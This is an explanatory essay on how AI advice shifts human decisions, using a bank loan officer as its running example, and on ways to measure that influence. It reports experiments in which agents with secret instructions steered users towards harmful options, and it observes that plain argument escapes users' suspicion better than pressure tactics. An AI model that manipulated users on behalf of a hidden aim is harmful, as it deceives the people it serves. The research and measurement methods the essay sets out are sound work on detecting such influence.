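Both officers have a d′ of about 1. The first has a c of 0 and the second a c of about −0.5, so the second requires less evidence to decline.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) measured both quantities in 290 people in the United Kingdom. Participants looked at sets of 16 words, some deliberately misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. They did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. One group worked alone. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time: one saw only the recommendation, one also saw an explanation, and one also had tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had the tools but no recommendation.

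The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they did differ in their thresholds for saying that a theme was present, which an evaluation of accuracy alone would have missed. People who worked alone were reluctant to say so, with a threshold (c) of about 1.16. A bare recommendation lowered c by 0.19, a recommendation with tools by 0.21, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. Among people who saw the bare or the explained recommendation, the threshold also fell between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, so they were still adapting to the system.

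A lower threshold isn't always worse. These participants started out so cautious that a small drop brought them closer to neutral. How much evidence an officer should require depends on how bad it is to lend to someone who defaults compared with turning away someone who would have repaid. Zeiser thinks decision support can obscure this value judgement. In the experiment, the recommendation changed the balance between the two kinds of mistake without anyone having decided that it should.

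Benk and Miller's conclusion that support without a recommendation leaves the threshold unchanged is open to doubt. The group with tools alone had a threshold 0.09 below that of people working unaided, which was not a significant difference, but it was also only 0.10 away from that of the group with the bare recommendation. They also report that experts were as susceptible as novices, but their experts were lay participants who knew more about this kind of task, so the finding is weak evidence about a loan officer with twenty years of experience.

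### Whether the user decides at all

A loan officer who is unsure about an application can ask for more documents or pass the file to a colleague. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how AI advice affects people's willingness to hold off in this way. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers wanted the AI to give wrong answers, so they chose details that online texts seldom mention, and the model they used was nearly always wrong.

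In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the shares were 44% and 3%. The result was similar in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it. People declined 35% of the questions without AI and 1% with it. The loan officer also usually gets answers without asking, because the system makes a recommendation on every file.

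People with AI were also more confident. In the second experiment, their confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it. Across the experiments that measured correctness, when no money was at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people with AI must have accepted its wrong answer when they already had the correct one or could have reached it.

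Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. When participants earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less and answered more questions correctly. In the third experiment, where participants saw a reminder of the stakes before every question, the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it. The AI still reduced declining by about as much as before.

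The participants didn't know that the advice was bad, so its poor quality doesn't rule out sensible delegation, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it does. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has some reason to expect one to be right about the colour of a football shirt. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, most of the questions they no longer decline will get correct answers, and the harm will come from the few where the system is wrong and a doubtful person would previously have asked for help.

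A bank can look for this influence in figures it probably already has. If officers referred one file in eight to a colleague before the system arrived and now refer one in forty, the system has either resolved their doubts or stopped them from noticing those doubts. The referral rate alone can't show which happened, but the bank can use it to decide where to investigate.

### Aims the user cannot see

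The systems discussed so far were not set up to favour any option, but a deployer can make a system favour one without telling users. A lender, for example, might have its system favour the applications that earn it the highest fees. Sponsored recommendations are the familiar commercial form of this practice.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave such an aim to agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had 233 people talk to them. Some participants had to choose a product, such as a fitness tracker, and the others had to choose how to deal with a problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each case offered one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might cost more than the buyer's budget, or be cheap at first and then require a subscription. Participants rated the four options, talked with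 an agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

A neutral agent had instructions to help the user. A second agent had secret instructions to promote one of the harmful options. It earned 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 if it steered the user to another harmful option and none if the user chose the good one. A third agent had the same aim, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as guilt and false urgency.

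| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products: cases where the user switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Products: users who found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Products: users who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Personal problems: cases where the user switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
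| Personal problems: users who found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Personal problems: users who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The tactics did not make users switch more often, but in the product cases, more than twice as many people mentioned a motive when the agent used them. An operator who wanted to steer customers would therefore do better to avoid these tactics, and a user who watches for pressure and flattery will miss an agent that just argues for the wrong product. Even with the neutral agent, a fair number of people ended up with a harmful option. In the study's abstract, that figure is 35.8% for products instead of 28.3%, which would narrow the gap between the agents but not close it.

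The study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users*, people chose bad options five to eight times as often when the AI pushed them. The rates in the table are only two to three times as high, so the newspaper may be comparing odds, which exaggerates differences between common events. The choices were hypothetical, and the products had no brand names or reputations that a buyer could look up.

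Hiding a system's commercial interests from users may matter less than one would think. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, August 2026) reports an experiment with two index funds, one of which was better whatever the investor's preferences. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot had just as much influence on participants who learned that it belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice.

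In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the aim was written in the system's instructions, where an auditor with access could read it. Without access, the bank can still give the system pairs of applications that differ only in what the vendor would earn and see whether the recommendations change. The officer can't do this from her desk, and a single recommendation to approve an expensive loan looks the same to her whether it is based on the applicant's income or the vendor's fee.

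### Effects that remain when the system is gone

Vicente and Matute showed in *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023) that users can adopt an AI's mistakes. In three experiments, participants sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis, some with help from an AI that made a systematic error. The assisted participants repeated the error, and they kept making the same kind of mistake when they later did the task without help.

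Glickman and Sharot found a similar drift in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad. People have a slight tendency to answer "sad", and an algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated it. New participants who worked with that algorithm gave an initial answer before seeing the algorithm's. Over the session, their initial answers also moved towards "sad". The effect was larger than when people worked with other people, and participants were often unaware of how much the algorithm had affected them.

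The loan officer who writes down her verdict before she sees the system's recommendation has some protection from its influence on that file. These results suggest that this protection weakens over two years, because her verdicts may have moved towards the system's earlier recommendations. A bank that tests her by hiding the recommendation for a week could underestimate the system's influence, since some of it would remain in the decisions she makes alone. Only her decisions from before the system arrived, or those of officers who have never used it, would give a comparison free of that influence.

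Both studies used simple visual tasks and short sessions, whereas lending is slower and more varied. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026), a trial at the University of Stavanger, comes closer to office work. It gave managers three business cases. Half of the managers received good AI advice on the first two, which were about the price of a warehouse and the chance that a job candidate was actually outstanding. In the third, everyone received bad advice to spend another $10 million on a failing project because the company had already spent $90 million on it. The trial tests whether good advice makes people more willing to follow bad advice later, but not what they would do without any advice.

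Rønning's registry entry, last updated in November 2026, lists the trial as completed but gives no results. The results may be inconclusive because only 102 managers took part, and the plan called for at least 200 with leadership experience. According to the registration, a null result should count as insufficient evidence, not as proof that there is no effect.

### What users report about the influence

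Few of these experiments asked participants whether the system had influenced them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl did in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023). They gave 767 Americans a dilemma in which one person must die to save five. Before answering, each participant read a short statement arguing for or against the sacrifice, written by the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. Participants' verdicts tended to follow the statement they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said the statement hadn't influenced them.

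Disliking AI doesn't seem to protect people from its influence either. *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people"), an article on the Ukrainian news site Ракурс, describes a set of investment experiments with more than 1,250 participants that researchers at City St George's, University of London, published in 2026. Participants first said whether they wanted advice from a person or an AI, and most preferred a person. They then made an investment decision with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change their decision. They gave AI advice as much weight as human advice.

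The researchers compare this to a student who prefers videos but learns better from text. Distrust may determine whom people ask for advice but have little effect on what they do with the advice they get. A loan officer uses the adviser her bank has chosen, so her distrust has little chance to affect her decisions. If she concludes from her distrust that the recommendation can't be affecting her, she is probably wrong. However, the experiment doesn't show that people draw this conclusion, because participants reported a preference and didn't estimate how much the advice had influenced them.

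Wang and colleagues came closer to comparing people's estimates with the measured effect. After each product, participants ranked the seller's description, the AI summary and the reviews by how helpful they were. They ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it affected their rating more than the reviews did in roughly 27% to 28%. The second figure may be too low, because the paper gives almost the same percentage for cases in which the summary had more influence but participants ranked the reviews higher. Both percentages can be right only if nobody ever ranked the summary above the reviews when it had influenced them more.

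Participants had some idea of what had influenced their ratings. Their rankings of the sources matched the measured influence in about two-thirds of cases, and sources they ranked higher tended to have shifted their ratings more. Wang and colleagues emphasise that most mistakes were in one direction, with about 28% underrating the summary's influence and about 5% overrating it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants ranked the reviews above the summary in more than four out of five cases. Almost any mismatch, including one caused by random movement in the ratings, would therefore count as underrating the summary.

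### Why people misreport the causes of their judgements

Psychologists have long known that people can be wrong about why they chose something. The classic account is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, and explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

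Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind a judgement. People know the result, and they often know what they were looking at or thinking about. When asked why they reached it, they look for a plausible cause, using the same general ideas about human behaviour that they would use to explain a stranger's choice. The answer feels like a memory, but it is correct only when the real cause is one that people expect to matter.

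Their best evidence comes from comparing participants with observers. They described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part and asked them what would affect a person's judgement in that situation. The observers' guesses closely resembled the participants' explanations of their own judgements, including the mistakes. If participants had been able to observe their own reasoning, their explanations should have been more accurate than the observers' guesses.

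Under this theory, a loan officer can sometimes be right about how the recommendation affected her. A word in large type at the top of the screen is a much more obvious cause than the position of a pair of stockings. She may readily credit the system if she considers it a good reason to approve a loan. She is more likely to overlook it if she sees herself as someone who judges for herself or doesn't trust software. One of Wang and colleagues' participants wrote, "I listen to people over AI", and someone with that view of herself will naturally rank the reviews first. The other routes of influence are even harder to report. An officer can remember reading "decline", but she can't remember a lower evidence threshold or a doubt that never occurred to her, because neither is an event she experienced.

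Critics have questioned how far the stockings study supports the theory. In a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, Newell and Shanks pointed out that position may have worked indirectly. Shoppers may have gone from left to right, compared each pair with the one before, and tended to favour the latest when they saw no difference. If so, a shopper who said she chose by how the stockings looked would be describing her reasoning fairly well, and the researchers' question about position would have missed it. Similarly, when the loan officer cites a thin employment history after the recommendation led her to look for it, her report is incomplete rather than false. The bank still couldn't learn about the recommendation's influence by asking her.

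### Whether the denials are sincere

People may know that the advice swayed them but prefer not to admit it. Denying the influence is more flattering, especially on a moral question, and a bank officer paid for independent judgement has even more reason to deny it. The 80% figure from Krügel and colleagues can't rule this out.

Their question can also be read in more than one way. A participant who already leaned towards the sacrifice, and became surer after reading the statement, might fairly say it hadn't influenced her if she took the question to be about changing her mind. And most denials could be true even when the advice clearly affects the group. If a statement changes the verdict of one person in five, the other four are right to say it didn't change theirs.

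Another of Krügel and colleagues' results addresses the second problem. The answers participants thought they would have given without the statement still tended to agree with whichever statement they had read. Because the statements were assigned at random, the two groups should have held similar opinions beforehand and, on average, given similar answers without a statement, yet their imagined answers differed. Either many participants were mistaken about what they would have said, or they were protecting their image by repeating the answer they had just given. The result removes the ambiguity of the word "influence" but doesn't rule out face-saving.

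Nisbett and Wilson's observers had no choice of their own to defend and still made the same mistakes as the participants, so embarrassment isn't necessary to produce such explanations. But that evidence comes from tasks like choosing stockings, and someone might be more embarrassed about obeying a chatbot.

Wang and colleagues had participants rank sources by helpfulness, and there is nothing shameful in ranking a summary first. But helpfulness is different from influence. A careful participant could answer that the reviews helped her most, because they were detailed and honest, and also know that the summary had influenced her more. The ratings of Sabour and colleagues' agents have the same weakness. They do show that users who had been steered to a harmful option mostly didn't hold it against the agent, which is hard to explain if they had understood what it was doing. The 13.2% and 28.9%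 who mentioned an ulterior motive in the product cases are minimum figures, because nobody asked about motives and some people may have had suspicions they didn't write down.

Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments with money are the hardest to explain as face-saving, because participants who doubted the AI's answer could protect their earnings by saying "I don't know". In the second experiment, people with AI and money at stake declined only 2% of the questions and got 17% right, which works out to a loss of roughly six cents a question, compared with about one cent for people without AI. The people with AI also had high confidence, at 73.5, so they evidently believed their answers. This doesn't show what they would have said about the AI's part in those answers, though some would surely have mentioned it, since they had pressed a button to consult it.

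Benk and Miller, Vicente and Matute, and the City St George's researchers all measured influence by what people did, so their evidence of it doesn't depend on participants' honesty or the wording of a question. But this evidence can't show whether participants noticed the influence. To find that out, researchers have to ask participants to estimate the same quantity the study measures, and ideally pay them for accurate estimates.

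The case that people are sincerely mistaken about the system's influence is therefore good but incomplete, and it concerns groups more than individuals. An officer who says that the recommendation made no difference to a particular file may well be right, but she can't find out by thinking harder about it. A bank that wants to know how much its system influences decisions shouldn't rely on its officers' answers, even when it has good reason to believe they are honest.

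## Measuring how much the system changes decisions

If a bank can't learn about the system's influence by asking its officers, it has to look for that influence in their decisions. It probably already knows the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the system's recommendation. But this rate can be high even when the system changes few decisions, because officers might have made most of the same decisions without it. Suppose officers at one branch decide 90 of every 100 files as the system recommends. Most loan files are easy, so they might have decided 88 of the 100 that way on their own. At a second branch, which gets harder files, officers match the recommendation in only 75 of every 100 cases but would have matched it in 50 without the system. The system changes far more decisions at the second branch, even though agreement is lower there.

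The system's causal contribution is the difference between what users decide with the system and what they would decide under a stated baseline. If p₁ is the share of decisions that match the recommendation when officers see it, and p₀ is the share that would match it under the baseline, then

causal contribution = p₁ − p₀

This gives 2 percentage points at the first branch and 25 at the second. The agreement rate is p₁ alone.

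Counting how often users reject a system's advice can also give a misleading picture of its influence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant for security analysts, who decide whether alerts about a computer network are real attacks. The assistant drafts a report on each alert and recommends what to do. When analysts struck out the recommendation, they still reused a median of 94.2% of the draft, compared with 97.2% when they kept it. An analyst who rejects the advice may therefore have accepted most of the assistant's account of what happened. The reused text doesn't prove that the draft affected her verdict, since she might have written much the same text herself, but a manager who counted only accepted recommendations would have no reason to check whether it did.

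Finding p₀ is the hard part, because nobody observes what an officer would have decided in other circumstances. Researchers can ask for her judgment before she sees the advice, withhold the system from randomly chosen cases, or randomise which option it recommends.

### Judgments before and after the advice

In the simplest design, the officer records her own judgment, sees the recommendation and then decides. When the judgment is a number, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

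weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the officer thinks an applicant can safely borrow €100,000, the system recommends €160,000, and she settles on €130,000. The weight of advice is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.5, so she moved halfway towards the recommendation. A value of 0 means she kept her original figure, 1 means she adopted the recommendation, and a negative value means she moved away from it.

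The weight of advice can't be calculated when the system recommends exactly the officer's first figure, because the denominator is then zero. It also exaggerates small differences. If she starts at €100,000, the system recommends €102,000 and she settles on €104,000, the weight of advice is 2, although her figure has hardly changed. A branch with an average of 0.5 might have ten officers who each go halfway, or five who adopt every recommendation and five who ignore them all. The bank would want to handle those two branches very differently.

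People also change their minds without advice. An officer who looks at a file twice may notice something she missed, and the formula includes that change in the system's weight. A comparison group that reconsiders without a recommendation corrects for this. If officers in that group raise their figure from €100,000 to €110,000 on average, the system accounts for only €20,000 of the €30,000 change, and its weight falls from a half to a third.

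Asking for a first judgment can alter the result, because an officer who has written down a figure may defend it. The bank then measures how much the system influences officers who commit to a figure first, even though its officers normally read the recommendation straight away. The comparison also leaves out any earlier drift in an officer's first judgments, of the kind Glickman and Sharot found.

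Before-and-after judgments are better evidence of influence than surveys of trust. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) recommends measuring influence by the change from an initial judgment. In its experiment, an AI argued for a ranking of investments that the researchers had chosen beforehand. The 88 participants who described their investment experience as advanced or expert moved less towards the AI's ranking than the other 152, but they rated the AI higher on moral trust. A bank that relied on those trust ratings would have wrongly concluded that the more experienced group was influenced more. The less experienced participants did say they felt more influenced, so self-reports can still be useful. The comparison was exploratory and relied on participants' own descriptions of their experience.

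### Withholding the system at random

A stronger design lets users work as usual but hides the system from them in randomly chosen cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues, 2023) analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decided whether newly arrested people could go free on a written promise to return or had to post cash bail. Court staff calculated a risk score for everyone from factors such as age and criminal history, but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even.

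Since nobody chose who got an even number, the two groups of cases were alike on average, and any difference in the judge's decisions beyond chance came from seeing the score. This comparison didn't require asking the judge for a preliminary opinion.

Seeing the score had little overall effect on how harsh the decisions were. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) also compared each decision with the recommendation accompanying the score, including when the judge never saw it. Decisions matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases when the judge saw the score and about 70% when the judge didn't, so anyone who knew only the 75% figure would have greatly overestimated the recommendation's influence. The recommendations also didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions.

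An average effect near zero can hide changes that cancel out. If a score leads judges to add cash bail in ten cases out of a hundred and remove it in ten others, the bail rate stays the same, but twenty people get a different decision. Imai and colleagues found signs of a similar pattern on a smaller scale, where the score seemed to make decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it classed as risky. Agreement with the hidden recommendation is a useful second measure because it counts changes towards the recommendation whether they make decisions stricter or more lenient.

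The baseline in this trial was cases decided without a score, in a court where the judge saw scores in other cases. The comparison therefore leaves out any lasting effect of earlier scores on the judge.

A bank could run the same test by calculating a recommendation for every file and hiding a random selection of them from its officers. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a change in agreement from 70% to 75%, it would need about 1,250 files with the recommendation shown and 1,250 with it hidden. If it hid only one recommendation in ten, it would need roughly 7,200 files in total. Managers may object to deciding some applications without the system's help, but the bank doesn't know whether that help makes its decisions better or worse until it has run the test.

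### An agent that took sides by coin flip

Researchers can also show everyone a recommendation and randomise which option it favours. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the most detailed experiment of this kind on 27 October 2026. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) is Anthropic's summary for general readers. In the full paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin examined whether experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

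Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, spent about an hour working with Claude Code, an agent that used the model Claude Opus 4.8 to write and run programs. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. Each analyst had to use data on the farms to estimate how much the service raised productivity, and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% to justify extending it.

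The analysis involved four decisions on which competent people could differ. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of choosing whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined the agent's lean, the option it would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts didn't know that the leans were assigned.

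Because of the coin flip, we don't need to know what the analysts would have preferred. Suppose all fifty would have chosen yield per hectare on their own. The agent would still favour that option for only about half of them, so if it had no influence, about half of the choices would match the option it favoured. The same is true however the analysts' preferences are divided.

In fact, 86% of the choices matched. Agreement was high on all four decisions:

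| Decision | The two options | Choices that matched the lean | Effect of the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or per hectare | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or every farm equally | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels of productivity, or changes over time | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those enrolled in the service | 81% | 62 points |

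The last column is calculated from the column before it. With a fair coin, the effect of the lean is the share of choices that matched it minus the share that didn't, or twice the agreement rate minus one. For the four decisions together, that is 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72. Herdağdelen and colleagues report as their main estimate that an agent favouring an option raised the chance that an analyst would choose it by 72 percentage points.

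That effect can sound larger or smaller depending on the measure. An analyst chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent opposed it, which makes the choice about six times as likely and its odds about 38 times as high. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) confirms that the five- to eightfold increase reported for Sabour and colleagues' experiment was in the odds, and gives the difference as up to 38 percentage points for products. Someone explaining influence to users should give both percentages.

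Some analysts had taken a side before the agent gave its view, so their choices before and after could also be compared. Of these analysts, 60% switched when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. The 6% rate shows how often analysts switched without the agent arguing for it, a baseline that a simple weight of advice lacks. The registered estimate of the difference is 53 points.

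However, the agent stated its view first in 77% of the 200 decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), and in many of these the analyst probably had no opinion yet. A study that measured only changes of mind would have missed most of the agent's influence, because the agent mainly supplied a view where the analyst had none instead of overturning an existing one.

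The agent did this without tricks, by "making the case for only one option" and seldom explaining why a competent analyst might choose the other. In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But a study of fifty people could easily miss a moderate difference between experienced and inexperienced analysts, and the investment experiment did find one.

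### The weaker effect on the final recommendation

The coin flip also determined whether the agent would favour extending the service or discontinuing it. The agent's influence was smaller here. When it favoured extension, 54% of analysts recommended extension, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuation.

A difference of this size among fifty people could be chance. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports two p-values, each the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent's lean had no effect. Without adjustment, the p-value was 0.037. In the main analysis, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics, the estimated effect was 17 points with a p-value of 0.069, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. Both analyses tested only for movement towards the agent's lean, and two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.07 and 0.14. The main result is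 compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of about 40 points.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports the researchers' explanation that the agent had less left to influence when the analysts made their recommendation, because by then they had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with. But the agent had already influenced the choices behind that estimate. Suppose the gain is 5% when yield is measured per hectare and 2% when it is measured per unit of cost, and the board's threshold is between the two. An analyst who accepts the agent's case for hectares will recommend extension, even while applying the threshold correctly.

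In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict the analysts' recommendations from only the four leans set by coin flip. Their predictions were correct for 82% of the analysts who recommended either extension or discontinuation. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been correct for 61%. Nobody has repeated the analysis with a second group, and predictions fitted to so few people can look more accurate than they are. But the leans were random, so they couldn't have predicted the recommendations by reflecting the analysts' own preferences.

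Similarly, a bank officer's decision may look independent if the system calculates an applicant's disposable income and she then applies the lending policy herself. Hiding only the system's "approve" or "decline" would not remove the influence of that calculation. The bank should also randomise or withhold the income figure, at least on test files, and see whether her final decision changes.

### What the analysts knew about the influence

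After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. On a separate question, 52% described the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, though the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others. None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent's position, and those who followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

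The gap between 77% and 15% may overstate the share of analysts who didn't know that the agent had influenced them. The analysts had to justify their choices, and people normally do that by giving their reasons, not by saying where they first heard them. An analyst who learned an argument from a textbook wouldn't mention the textbook either. The agent's arguments were also honest and reasonable, so some analysts may have understood them, agreed with them and known where they came from. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

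The 52% figure is also weak evidence of a mistake because it concerns the final recommendation, on which the agent's direct influence was modest and uncertain. An analyst who compared her estimate with the board's threshold had some reason to call the result her own, even if she had overlooked the agent's part in producing the estimate.

The experiment shows that a manager couldn't have detected the influence by reading the analysts' explanations, but it didn't measure influence awareness, which is how closely a user's estimate of the influence matches the measured influence. That would have required asking the analysts a more direct question, such as "If the agent had argued for the other option, how likely is it that you would have chosen that one?" Researchers could compare the average answer with the measured influence of 72 points. An average of 20% would mean the analysts as a group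 greatly underestimated the effect.

### Why the group without an agent is a poor baseline

Another 11 analysts did the task without an agent, and they seem like a natural baseline. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used an agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the analysts with an agent. These differences seem to show that the agent made analysts faster and far more accurate.

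The agent may have improved accuracy, but the analysts who worked without it had chosen to do so, and on average they had less experience, as Mediafax notes. Less experienced people tend to make more mistakes and take longer with or without an agent. Random assignment, which was used for the 86% figure but not for the accuracy comparison, would have made the two groups comparable. A bank makes the same error if it compares officers who volunteered for a new system with those who declined it.

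The main result has limits too. The study used one model and one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years or less of professional analysis experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They had also deliberately strengthened the agent's leanings to make the effect measurable, so an agent in ordinary use may influence people less.

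However, an ordinary agent isn't neutral. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin flips in the experiment pushed analysts in different directions, but in ordinary use the agent would push nearly all of them in the same direction. A client who hired three firms might then mistake their agreement for three independent opinions.

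### Two baselines for the same 86%

The share of the analysts' lean-matching choices that depended on the agent can be 84% or 42%, based on which baseline is used. These percentages are calculated from the published 86% and are not findings of the study.

Out of 100 decisions, 86 matched the lean and 14 didn't. If nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the 14 analysts who went against the lean must have held firm views. The coin is equally likely to land for or against a firm view, so about 14 others held firm views that happened to match the lean. In the remaining 72 or so decisions, the analyst would have chosen whichever option the agent favoured. So about 84% (72/86) of the decisions that matched the lean would have gone the other way if the agent had argued the other side.

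If the agent had had no influence, the coin would still have matched the analysts' own choices in 50 of the 100 decisions, so 50 of the 86 matches would have happened anyway. Only the other 36 matches, or 42% of the 86, depended on the agent. The two answers are consistent because in half of the 72 decisions that the agent could have turned either way, it happened to argue for what the analyst would have chosen without it.

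A bank worried that a vendor may be steering its officers should compare the decisions they make when the system recommends one option with those they make when it recommends the opposite. This measures how much decisions would change if the recommendations did. A bank that wants to know whether buying the system has changed its lending should instead withhold the system at random and compare decisions made with and without it. Randomising the direction of the recommendations gives a larger difference that is easier to detect, but the "no influence" figure is hypothetical, because an officer who worked without the system might frame the whole problem differently.

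A bank can't randomise which option the system favours for real applicants when one recommendation is clearly right, because it would have to give its officers bad advice on purpose. It can do so with test files, or with real decisions where both options are defensible, such as which of two suitable repayment plans to offer.

### Why an average cannot settle a single case

An applicant may ask whether the officer would have approved her loan if the system hadn't recommended declining it. The officer has already seen the recommendation, so nobody can observe the decision the officer would have made without it. Randomising which applications are shown with a recommendation can measure how much the system changes decisions on average across a group, but not whether it changed the decision for any one applicant.

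Different patterns of behaviour could produce the 72-point effect. Perhaps 72% of analysts follow the agent whatever it favours and 28% never do. Or perhaps every analyst follows it on some decisions and not on others, depending on how tired she is or whether a colleague has just interrupted her. The average is the same in both cases, and it doesn't show which decisions the agent changed.

An experiment can still give a range for the share of matching decisions that depended on the system. Tian and Pearl derived the general result in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). When the comparison is randomised,

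(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ share that depended on the system ≤ (1 − p₀) / p₁

with an upper limit of 100%. The lower figure is exact if nobody reacts against the system. The upper figure applies if as many people as possible do, because each of them hides a decision that the system changed in the other direction.

| Comparison | p₁ | p₀ | Average effect | Share of matches that depended on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
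| Analysts, if the agent had argued the other side | 86% | 14% | 72 points | 84% to 100% |
| Analysts, if the agent had had no influence | 86% | 50% | 36 points | 42% to 58% |
| Judge, if staff had withheld the risk score | about 75% | about 70% | about 5 points | about 7% to 40% |

The judge's range is wide because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving a small average effect. If the judge never reacted against the score, the score changed about one in fourteen of the decisions that matched it. That share could be as high as two in five if the judge sometimes reacted against the score. The table leaves out sampling error, which would widen all three ranges.

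Information about the case can narrow the range. For example, a bank with enough self-employed applicants with short credit histories could calculate the range separately for them. The range narrows to a single value if officers never decline a certain kind of file when the recommendation is hidden. In that case, whenever they decline such a file after a recommendation to do so, the recommendation made the difference. Otherwise, the bank can honestly tell the applicant only about files like hers: "When our officers see a recommendation to decline an application like yours, they decline 60% of the time, and without it they decline 45%." The bank shouldn't claim from those figures that the system did or didn't cause her rejection.

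### When influence makes decisions better

None of these measures shows whether the influence was good. In the Anthropic experiment, both options were defensible, so nobody could score the influence as right or wrong. Where there is a right answer, two officers can be equally open to influence, yet one becomes more accurate and the other less. Suppose each decides 70 of 100 files correctly on her own and changes 20 decisions after seeing the recommendation. The first corrects 15 mistakes and makes 5 new ones, so she finishes with 80 correct. The second corrects 8 and makes 12, so she finishes with 66.

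Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, based a set of measures on this distinction. They record whether the user's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. A clinician benefits when correct advice leads them to replace a wrong diagnosis with the right one, and is harmed when wrong advice leads them to give up a right diagnosis. Counting these two patterns separately keeps the benefit from hiding the harm. Campagner and colleagues continued this work on influence metrics in 2026 with four studies of 330 clinicians in total.

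These counts start from a first judgment, so they have the weaknesses of any before-and-after design. For example, a clinician might have corrected her own mistake on a second look even without the system. The counts also require a reliable right answer. In medicine, a biopsy or an expert panel can often provide one later, but in lending one is often unavailable.

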